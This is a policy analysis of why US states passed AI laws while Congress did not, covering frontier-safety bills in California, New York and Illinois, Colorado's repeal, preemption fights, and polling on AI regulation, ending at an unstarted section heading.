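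In three online experiments published in 2025, with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from current harms. Participants who read headlines about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, takes this as evidence against simple distraction in individuals but notes that the effect on official agendas, funding and regulators' attention remains open. These are limited, while a person's capacity for worry may not be. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also doubts the distraction argument, partly because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment boom and the talk of extinction.

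So far, there is little sign that attention to concrete harms has crowded out concern about catastrophe. The day before he signed Adam's Law, Newsom signed laws requiring California to write rules for independent organisations that evaluate the safety risks of AI models, and to keep a registry of AI auditors (Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026)). In Washington, Josh Hawley chaired the September 2025 hearing where the parents testified about chatbots. Less than two weeks later, he and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models for federal testing, including for loss of control. The two senators had proposed licensing such models in 2023, so their interest predated the parents' testimony, and it evidently continued afterwards.

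It is harder to judge whether these stories make broader rules more likely. Adam's Law requires companies to assess risks before they release a product, which is also central to proposals for frontier AI. Legislators and regulators who get used to asking for such assessments might find it easier to extend them to more powerful models.

But politicians can also treat child safety and catastrophic risk separately. When Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, he told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them but leave child-safety protections alone. Stories about children had given chatbot laws some protection from the White House, but the order made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53.

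## Why did US states legislate when Congress did not?

In 2025 Congress passed one major statute on harm from AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The states passed roughly 100 AI laws that year according to Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, or 159 according to Brennen (2026) in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

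| Year | State AI bills introduced | State AI laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 200 | Perhaps 40 |
| 2024 | Over 600 | Nearly 100 |
| 2025 | About 1,200 | 100 to 160 |
| 2026 | Over 1,500 | 109 by 1 July |

The bill counts up to 2025 come from MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. The 2026 figure comes from Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine lobbies for startups and has some reason to stress the volume. The National Conference of State Legislatures had already counted more than 800 bills by March, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). The estimate for laws enacted in 2023 was obtained by subtracting from the three-year total of 276 in Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), and it is rough because the lists don't match exactly.

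Most of these laws have little to do with risk. Hayden found that only 33 of the 276 placed specific duties on companies or others that develop or use AI, and just 12 states had passed one. He classes 69 as consumer protection, a looser category. Another 43 were budget laws, which funded things like university courses and wildfire forecasting. Even among the 2025 bills, the most common subject was government's own use of AI, with 223, according to the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*.

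States legislated when Congress did not partly because there are fifty state legislatures that could each pass a law, and only one Congress. The contrast is much smaller on frontier AI, where only three states have passed a broad safety law and the other 47 have done little or nothing more than Congress.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first bill on frontier AI safety to pass an American legislature. Developers of the largest models would have had to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The final text of *SB 1047* also would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm".

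An early version passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1, The American Prospect reports. Wiener then made concessions. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes how he replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and many startups and investors also opposed it. Its supporters included a large service workers' union and more than a hundred Hollywood stars.

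Both sides had polls in their favor. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted one in which more voters opposed the bill than supported it, but did not at first publish the full results, and the American Prospect found the wording slanted. A YouGov poll cited by Fortune (2024) found nearly 80 percent support nationally. The most useful poll is probably AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, because the institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. Among 1,018 likely California voters, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. When the pollsters named prominent people on each side and asked voters whom they agreed with, the supporters' lead shrank to 48–33. The question was slightly different, but the smaller lead suggests that many voters did not hold firm views. AIPI acknowledged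 that AI was less salient than other political issues.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He wrote that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict rules even for basic functions.

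This was probably not the main reason. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also selects models by computing power and adds a test of company revenue, which is an even weaker indicator of danger. It differed from the earlier bill in the burden it placed on developers.

After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Wiener used their 2025 report to rebuild his proposal around transparency. One draft of SB 53 followed the group's advice on outside assessment by requiring yearly audits, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Although the audits would not have started until 2030, legislators removed them shortly before the final votes, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The report gave Newsom and Wiener a basis for agreement, but its recommendations were still vulnerable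 to lobbying.

### New York and Illinois

New York followed a similar path in less time. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred companies from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a provision that SB 53 lacks (Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025)). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it early in 2026. The amendments removed the ban, lowered the penalties and copied much of California's text. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gave its regulators the power to write further rules (Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026)). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

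Illinois became the third state to enact such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The bill passed the state House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Its main duties and yearly audits begin in 2028.

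| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
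| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The biggest loss is the ban in the first row, which would have let the state argue in court that a developer should not have released a model at all. The three enacted laws mostly require developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. The penalties are also much smaller. If the computing for a model cost $100 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $10 million for a first violation. California's enacted law caps the fine at $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the law's heavier duties.

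Some of the losses come from how terms are defined. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute complained to the San Francisco Public Press about a loophole in California's rules on the theft of model weights. Companies must report a theft only if it leads to death or injury, which is too late for the report to give much warning.

The Illinois audits restore part of what Newsom vetoed, but auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something dangerous. TechNet, an industry group, worried instead that auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgements without a national standard. Both are probably right, and the second problem will be worse if Illinois later asks auditors to judge the models themselves.

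### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed a broad AI law, the Colorado AI Act, in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The law would have imposed a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination on developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing, and required them to assess the risks of their systems.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 while complaining that it created a "complex compliance regime", and formed a working group to revise it. In a 2025 special session, legislators failed to agree on changes and only moved the start date from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act for the time being.

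Three weeks later, Polis signed a replacement that dropped the duty of care and the risk assessments (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). From January 2027, companies must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, and let them correct false data. People can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

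The repeal probably owed more to long-standing opposition to the law than to the federal government, despite the timing. Polis had wanted to weaken the law since the day he signed it, companies had lobbied against it for two years, and its replacement passed with large majorities from both parties. The lawsuits may have hurried legislators, who faced a June start date. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). No other state had copied the act in full, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

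### Why it is easier to pass a law in a state

The filibuster is the most obvious difference between Congress and state legislatures. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote, and neither party has held 60 seats since 2010. In nearly every state, a simple majority is enough. One party also controls both chambers and the governor's office in most states, including California, New York, Illinois and Colorado. Unified control can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026 and still passed no general AI law.

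State legislatures also face tighter deadlines than Congress, where a bill can sit in committee for two years without anyone having to decide on it. Most state legislatures finish their work by early summer, and a few, such as Texas's, hold a regular session only every other year. Many bills fail because sessions are short, but the deadline also forces legislators to settle for what they can agree on. Colorado legislators, for example, finished their replacement law at the end of the session, weeks before the old act was due to take effect.

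Sponsors in the states were also persistent and ambitious. Wiener introduced a new bill after the governor vetoed his earlier one. He and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, announced campaigns for Congress in late 2025. It's difficult to tell how much ambition contributed, because ambitious politicians in Congress also write AI bills, but state legislators in a majority party have a much better chance of getting theirs passed.

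Once California had a law, other states could copy it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template with nearly identical definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk. Copying saves legislators work and weakens opposition, since a company that already complies in California loses little if Illinois requires the same thing. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that it preferred federal rules, but that matching state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel". But Brennen counts only a handful of states that introduced similar frontier bills in 2026, and when he wrote in July, Illinois was the only one about to enact a full version. Connecticut copied only the whistleblower protections.

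States legislated partly because Congress had not. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state Senate, said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act." In the AIPI poll, 47 percent of California voters wanted their state to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34 percent wanted to leave regulation to the federal government.

### What studies of state legislatures found

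The main statistical study covers the years before ChatGPT. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues collected 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They tested which features of a state predicted that it would adopt an AI bill.

In the researchers' main model, each additional percentage point of unemployment cut a state's odds of adopting its first AI law by about 65 percent. They suggest that legislators feared looking indifferent to jobs if they passed AI laws in hard times. This is possible, but the pandemic could also explain the result. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short, and the model's steady time trend would not capture that interruption. The similar result for inflation is even weaker evidence, because the researchers used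 the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. The result could therefore reflect anything else that happened that year.

Democratic control of a state's government made adoption somewhat more likely, though the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The ideology of the legislature, the governor's party and Trump's share of the vote made no clear difference. Adoption by a neighbouring or politically similar state made no clear difference either. This seems to conflict with the copying of SB 53, but states had hardly anything to copy in 2018, and 27 laws on many subjects provide little data for detecting copying.

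The votes of individual legislators show more of a party divide. On 32 final votes, Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protect consumers from AI, while bills to promote the industry produced no clear split. Voting on AI also became more partisan over the period, faster than voting on other subjects.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, offers an explanation for the early cooperation, based on a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Neither party was closely associated with the issue at first, so a sponsor could present a bill as a matter of insurance or criminal justice, whichever was likely to cause less conflict. This became harder as lobbying grew more organised and legislators moved from study groups to restrictions. The survey had a response rate of about 2 percent, so the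 case studies are the better evidence.

Both studies imply that polarisation would grow, which was only partly true in 2026. Protection against discrimination became a partisan issue and lost support. But eight states under full Republican control and six under Democratic control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, and the Illinois frontier bill got almost every Republican vote. The share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties barely changed, from 32 percent in 2025 to 31 percent in 2026. The parties seem to disagree more about particular harms than about whether to regulate AI.

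### The attempt to stop the states

State laws would matter much less if Congress overrode them. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill. The bill was exempt from the filibuster, so Senate Republicans, who held 53 seats, could pass the moratorium without Democratic votes if they lost no more than three of their own members.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, and then abandoned the deal. She said Congress should not block states from protecting their citizens before it had passed federal protections for children and privacy. Hours later, on 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The outcome had depended on a few Republicans. The margin overstates the opposition because once the proposal was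 certain to fail, its supporters had no reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

State officials probably influenced those Republicans more than the general public did. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors asked their party's leaders to drop it. A Republican senator can dismiss a complaint from California more easily than one from a Republican governor at home. Governors and legislators were defending their own powers, and they would likely have objected to a ten-year ban on state laws in many other fields.

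Public opinion still helped. Blackburn said she wanted to protect children, the area where voters worry most about technology, and senators had no reason from the polls to fear losing votes by siding with the states. But few voters could have followed a dispute over one clause in an enormous budget bill. If public opinion had decided the matter, the same senators would probably also have passed some protections of their own, and they did not. A second attempt to pass a similar measure, by attaching it to the annual defence bill, failed that December.

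President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order can't cancel state laws, since only Congress or a court can do that. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March, and he threatened to withhold federal broadband money. Colorado's law was the only one named in the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

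The administration did little with these powers in the first half of 2026. The Commerce Department missed its deadline, and had still not released the list when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Colorado case appears to have been the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order (Proskauer, 2026), and the Justice Department's announcement did not mention the task force. An Associated Press report from June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), found no sign that the White House had withheld any money. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still cited Colorado's original act, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

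The order may still have discouraged some states. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025, though the total number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. Brennen did not find that states with more broadband money to lose were more likely to hold back, as would be expected if the threat to that money were responsible. States that had not yet legislated did have more broadband money on average, but mostly because of California, which usually passes its laws later in the year.

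The order may have had more influence on which laws states passed. It exempted child safety and data centre infrastructure, and states were very active on both in 2026. Brennen notes that both subjects would have attracted attention anyway, since parents and people living near data centres were already complaining. Illinois, which Edly-Allen described to the Associated Press as "pretty independent", passed its frontier law despite the order.

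## Why has strong support in polls so often not produced binding federal law?

A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 found that 91 percent of Americans thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also found that 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent were opposed. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that month, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast" and 8 percent said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In early October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 57 percent of registered voters thought the Trump administration took the risks of AI too lightly, and 54 percent thought Congress did.

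Such majorities date back to at least July 2023, when YouGov found that 72 percent of Americans preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up (Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023)). More than three years later, Congress hasn't passed a law that requires anyone to test a frontier model.

People usually blame indifferent voters or powerful companies, and both explanations are partly right. Support may also be weaker than it looks, people who support regulation may disagree about what it should contain, and a bill can fail at many points in Congress.

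### How much do voters care?

Very few voters choose AI when they have to pick a single issue. Just before the midterm elections, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, while 22 percent named the economy. But in exit polls a few days later, 56 percent of voters said that AI data centres had been a major factor in their decision, according to Tech Insider's *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026).

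| Poll | What voters had to do | Share for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October 2026 | Name the most important issue for their vote in their own words | Under 0.5% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Choose what drove their vote | 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Choose the most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News, October 2026 | Choose the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
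| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Rate AI data centres as a factor in their vote | 56% "crucial" or "major" |

Some of this comes from the difference between open questions, which people answer in their own words, and closed ones, which give them options. In an experiment the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published in 1987, only about 2 percent of Americans asked an open question about the country's most important problem mentioned the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. Another group heard those four problems as options but could still name a different one, and 60 percent chose one of the four. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, so the results can miss things they would take seriously if reminded of them.

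A list helped AI much less, however. AI still got only 1 to 3 percent when voters chose from a list, presumably because the list included the economy, whereas Schuman and Scott had left the most popular answers off theirs. The big jump comes from asking voters to rate one issue by itself. Someone who votes mainly on the cost of living can also call data centres, immigration and health care major factors, because voters can give that rating to any number of issues. Some people may also say "major" just to express dislike of data centres.

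The exit poll also asked about data centres, which people oppose for reasons that have little to do with dangerous models. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that voters worry about them mainly because of electricity prices, and treats the 56 percent as evidence that the issue mattered. The issue may have mattered, but a member of Congress can satisfy a voter who is angry about an electricity bill without regulating frontier AI.

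Both results can be right, because over half of voters may have held data centres against someone while hardly any chose a candidate for that reason. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal produced the 1 percent figure, found the same combination. When he asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on, AI companies ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

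The single-choice figures are the better guide for a legislator deciding whether to defy the majority, but even 1 percent can matter. If 1 percent of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by two points, enough to decide a close race. Hashim and colleagues make this argument by comparing AI with abortion and gun safety, which most voters have never ranked near the top but which have single-issue blocs large enough to swing elections. It isn't clear that AI has such a bloc yet, because people who name AI as their top issue may already vote reliably for one party.

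Neither party has much to gain from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better at handling it. Republicans led Democrats on AI by 42 to 40 percent in the September New York Times/Siena poll, which is within the margin of error (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but Democrats had not turned that into an advantage.

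Low salience can't be the whole explanation, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed almost unanimously even though deepfakes were never high on voters' lists of concerns. Low salience hurts a bill most when the bill has determined opponents, because legislators can then side with them with little political risk. This explanation fits 2023 to 2025 very well. It fits the autumn of 2026 less well, since AI was by then constantly in the news, although Congress had only a few weeks to react before the election.

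### Is the support as strong as it looks?

Support for a pause depends heavily on how the pollster asks. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organised the pause letter, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. When Quinnipiac University offered four options in 2026, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who accept a pause when it is the only proposal apparently prefer a milder option when they are given one.

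The general direction of opinion is much more stable. Together, the people who wanted to stop and those who wanted to slow down made up 77 percent, close to the 72 percent YouGov found in 2023. Opinion has not reversed for three years, so a legislator who ignored the polls because it might soon do so would have been wrong.

Most Americans also say they know little about AI. Quinnipiac University (2025) found in April that 12 percent felt they knew a great deal about it and 35 percent a good amount, which leaves more than half who felt they knew less. Their preference can still be reasonable, just as airline passengers are right to want aircraft certified even though few could explain how regulators do it. But people with little information are easier to persuade. In the AIPI poll on California's SB 1047, the supporters' lead shrank once voters heard who was on each side.

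Opponents of federal rules would probably argue that regulation helps China, so it matters whether people still support the rules after hearing that argument. The Quinnipiac question mentioned slower development but not China. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. This evidence is indirect, because respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them. Gallup similarly found that Americans want the country to advance in AI and also want safety rules.

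In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80 percent of Democrats and a smaller majority of Republicans, 61 percent, wanted stricter regulation. If a well-funded campaign cut the Republican figure by 15 points, many Republican legislators could oppose a bill without going against most of their own voters. That could explain a close defeat, but it does much less to explain why Congress has not voted on such a bill at all.

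### Agreement on testing, disagreement on the terms

Americans support specific rules about as strongly as they support regulation in general. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults in July 2026, found that 89 percent favoured making companies publish safety-test results, the same share favoured independent review before the most powerful systems are deployed, and 80 percent favoured giving the federal government power to block a risky system. The power to block a system goes well beyond any of the state laws on frontier AI.

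Elected members of the two parties also hold fairly similar views on most AI issues. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. They differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. However, the ratings rely partly on public statements, and members can easily express concern about safety before there is a bill to vote on.

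Each poll question is about one policy design, but the people who write a law must decide all at once which companies it covers, who does the testing, whether a model's developer can be sued, and what happens to laws that states have already passed. Members of Congress who support testing may still reject a bill because they object to its liability rules or because it has none.

In Kingdon's terms, the most widely shared worry about AI, its effect on jobs, still lacks a ready-made proposal. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same of illegal immigration. But Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, acknowledged after the election that he did not think there was yet a robust policy response. He mentioned retraining and rules on AI-related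 layoffs, but said it would be hard to tell when automation had caused a layoff.

The proposals on frontier AI are much further along, but they don't obviously address what voters fear. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. Testing can address both dangers, but the greater worry about human misuse makes it harder for a politician to explain to voters how a bill on frontier models would help them.

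### The Great American AI Act

The most divisive question about a federal law has been preemption, or whether it should override state laws on the same matter. The clearest example is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026 with two more members from each party. It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

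The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, while California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

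In return, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. According to a document from Trahan's office, the laws overridden would include a California law on disclosing training data. The document described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", and said that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. The draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

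People with ties to both parties objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by states into a federal maximum. His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft for addressing loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

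These critics wanted federal rules on frontier AI but preferred no federal law to this one. Their position makes sense if Congress would be unlikely to revisit the subject within three years, because states could not strengthen their laws in the meantime. The counterargument is that 47 states had no broad law on frontier AI to lose, and their residents would have gained one. Which side is right depends mostly on how much more the states would have done by 2029, which nobody knows.

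Preemption keeps coming up because it is what many AI companies most want from Congress. A federal law that left every state law in place would add to companies' duties without removing any. One that overrode state laws would lose the support of safety groups and of state officials from both parties, who helped defeat the moratorium in 2025. Almost everyone can therefore support "a federal standard" in a poll or a speech and then reject the version proposed.

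A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed on 23 July. Splitting a large proposal into smaller ones is a common way to reduce opposition, but it also leaves sponsors fewer provisions to bargain with. By early December neither proposal had become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

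### Eleven bills without a floor vote

On 17 September, the trade publication Broadband Breakfast reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. This count presumably excludes the KIDS Act, the child-safety package that the House passed in June. The Senate filibuster cannot have directly stopped the 11 bills, since the House had not yet voted on them, but it may have discouraged House leaders from spending time on bills that seemed likely to fail in the Senate.

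The majority party's leaders decide what reaches the House floor, and they rarely schedule a bill that divides their own members or embarrasses their president. Members can get around them with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of the 435 members sign it. This seldom works, but in November 2025 a petition on releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein reached 218 signatures despite months of opposition from Trump, and the bill then passed by 427 votes to 1. A House majority can overcome its leaders when members fear their voters enough, which evidently has not happened with AI.

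A bill that passed both chambers would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Trump still opposed strict regulation in November. In early October, according to coverage of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, he had said that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to safety principles that included independent audits. The agreement specified no consequences for a company that broke the principles. Its terms resemble what 86 percent of Americans had asked for, and it may have reduced the pressure for a statute.

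The barriers to passing a law in Congress apply to bills on every subject. Only a few percent of the bills introduced in a typical Congress become law, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which did, had to pass through the same committees and chambers. The barriers give each opponent several chances to stop a bill, so they matter much less when nobody powerful opposes it.

By December 2026, members of Congress were preparing another attempt at AI legislation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes bills still waiting in committee, on subjects from copyright to kill switches. Two House Democrats and a Republican were setting up a caucus on AI safety, and Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, proposed a joint committee modelled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946. A caucus is a group of like-minded members and cannot advance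 a bill. Responsibility for AI is currently spread over many committees, so a joint committee could matter more if Congress gave it power over legislation, as it did for atomic energy.

### Lobbying and quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually wins when the public is not paying attention. His main cases were the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The subject was technical and few voters followed it, so politicians had little reason to master it and relied on managers for expertise. Managers mostly got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. They had less control over executive pay once it became a public scandal, because politicians could then win votes by challenging them. Culpepper measured salience, meaning how much an issue matters to voters, largely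 by press coverage, which is closer to a measure of attention.

Until recently, AI policy had most of these features. It is technical, companies know far more about their models than legislators do, and few people vote on it. The number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a group that compiles lobbying disclosures. OpenAI's lobbying spending grew from $260,000 to about $1.8 million over the same period. Meta spent far more, with a total of more than $24 million on lobbying of all kinds in 2024. Disclosure forms list the subjects lobbyists discussed but not what they asked for, so the totals are weak evidence of influence.

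Individual decisions are more informative. The 2025 moratorium on state laws did best while few people had noticed it and collapsed once its opponents drew attention to it. In May 2026, a few private calls to Trump were enough to delay and soften the executive order on testing. Both episodes fit Culpepper's argument, although the first also shows that companies have had more success blocking federal rules than getting the federal law they want.

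His argument fits less well where the industry is divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said after the midterms that he would advocate for strong guardrails at the state and federal levels. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, replied that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it", he wrote. Many voters share the suspicion. In Verasight's survey, 43 percent thought that regulations drafted by the industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they were mainly for protecting the public.

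The evidence doesn't fully support Massie's complaint. If companies could buy the federal policy they wanted, Congress would have overridden the state laws in 2025. A more defensible claim is that lobbying has mattered because voters gave AI low priority and because a bill's opponents need to win at only one of many stages. If so, the explanations depend on one another, and it would be a mistake to assign each a separate share of the blame.

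### Background checks for gun buyers

A similar gap has existed for much longer on guns. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, polls found that about 90 percent of Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. In April 2013, a bipartisan proposal to extend checks to sales at gun shows and online got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. The House passed broader bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither.

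Support for gun background checks was weaker at the ballot box than in polls. In 2016, voters in Maine rejected a background check measure by about 52 percent to 48, and a similar measure in Nevada passed with barely more than half the vote. Washington State's measure had passed with 59 percent in 2014. Some voters who liked the principle probably disliked the particular text, or changed their minds during the campaign. In the closest equivalent for AI, by contrast, the side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026, according to Mills. Local votes on buildings are a poor test of support for rules on frontier models, but they show that dislike of the industry can last through a campaign.

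Gun control also mattered more to its opponents than to its supporters. Pew Research Center surveys in 2013 found that people who prioritized gun rights were more likely than supporters of gun control to have donated money or contacted an official about the issue. A senator from a rural state could reasonably expect to lose more votes by supporting background checks than by opposing them, even though most voters in the state wanted the checks.

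Congress eventually passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act in June 2022, a month after mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas. The act, which passed the Senate 65 to 33, required extra background checks on gun buyers under 21. It did not require checks on all private sales, which about 90 percent of people had supported nine years earlier, so even after the shootings the law was much narrower than what polls had favoured.

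Millions of gun owners vote on gun rights, but so far no comparable group of voters will punish a politician for requiring safety tests on AI models. The organised opponents of AI rules are mainly companies and investors, whose advantages are greatest when the public pays little attention. More attention to AI should therefore mostly help supporters of regulation, whereas attention to guns mobilises both sides. That could change if workers or investors come to believe that their incomes depend on fast development.

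## How can anyone measure whether discourse influenced policy?

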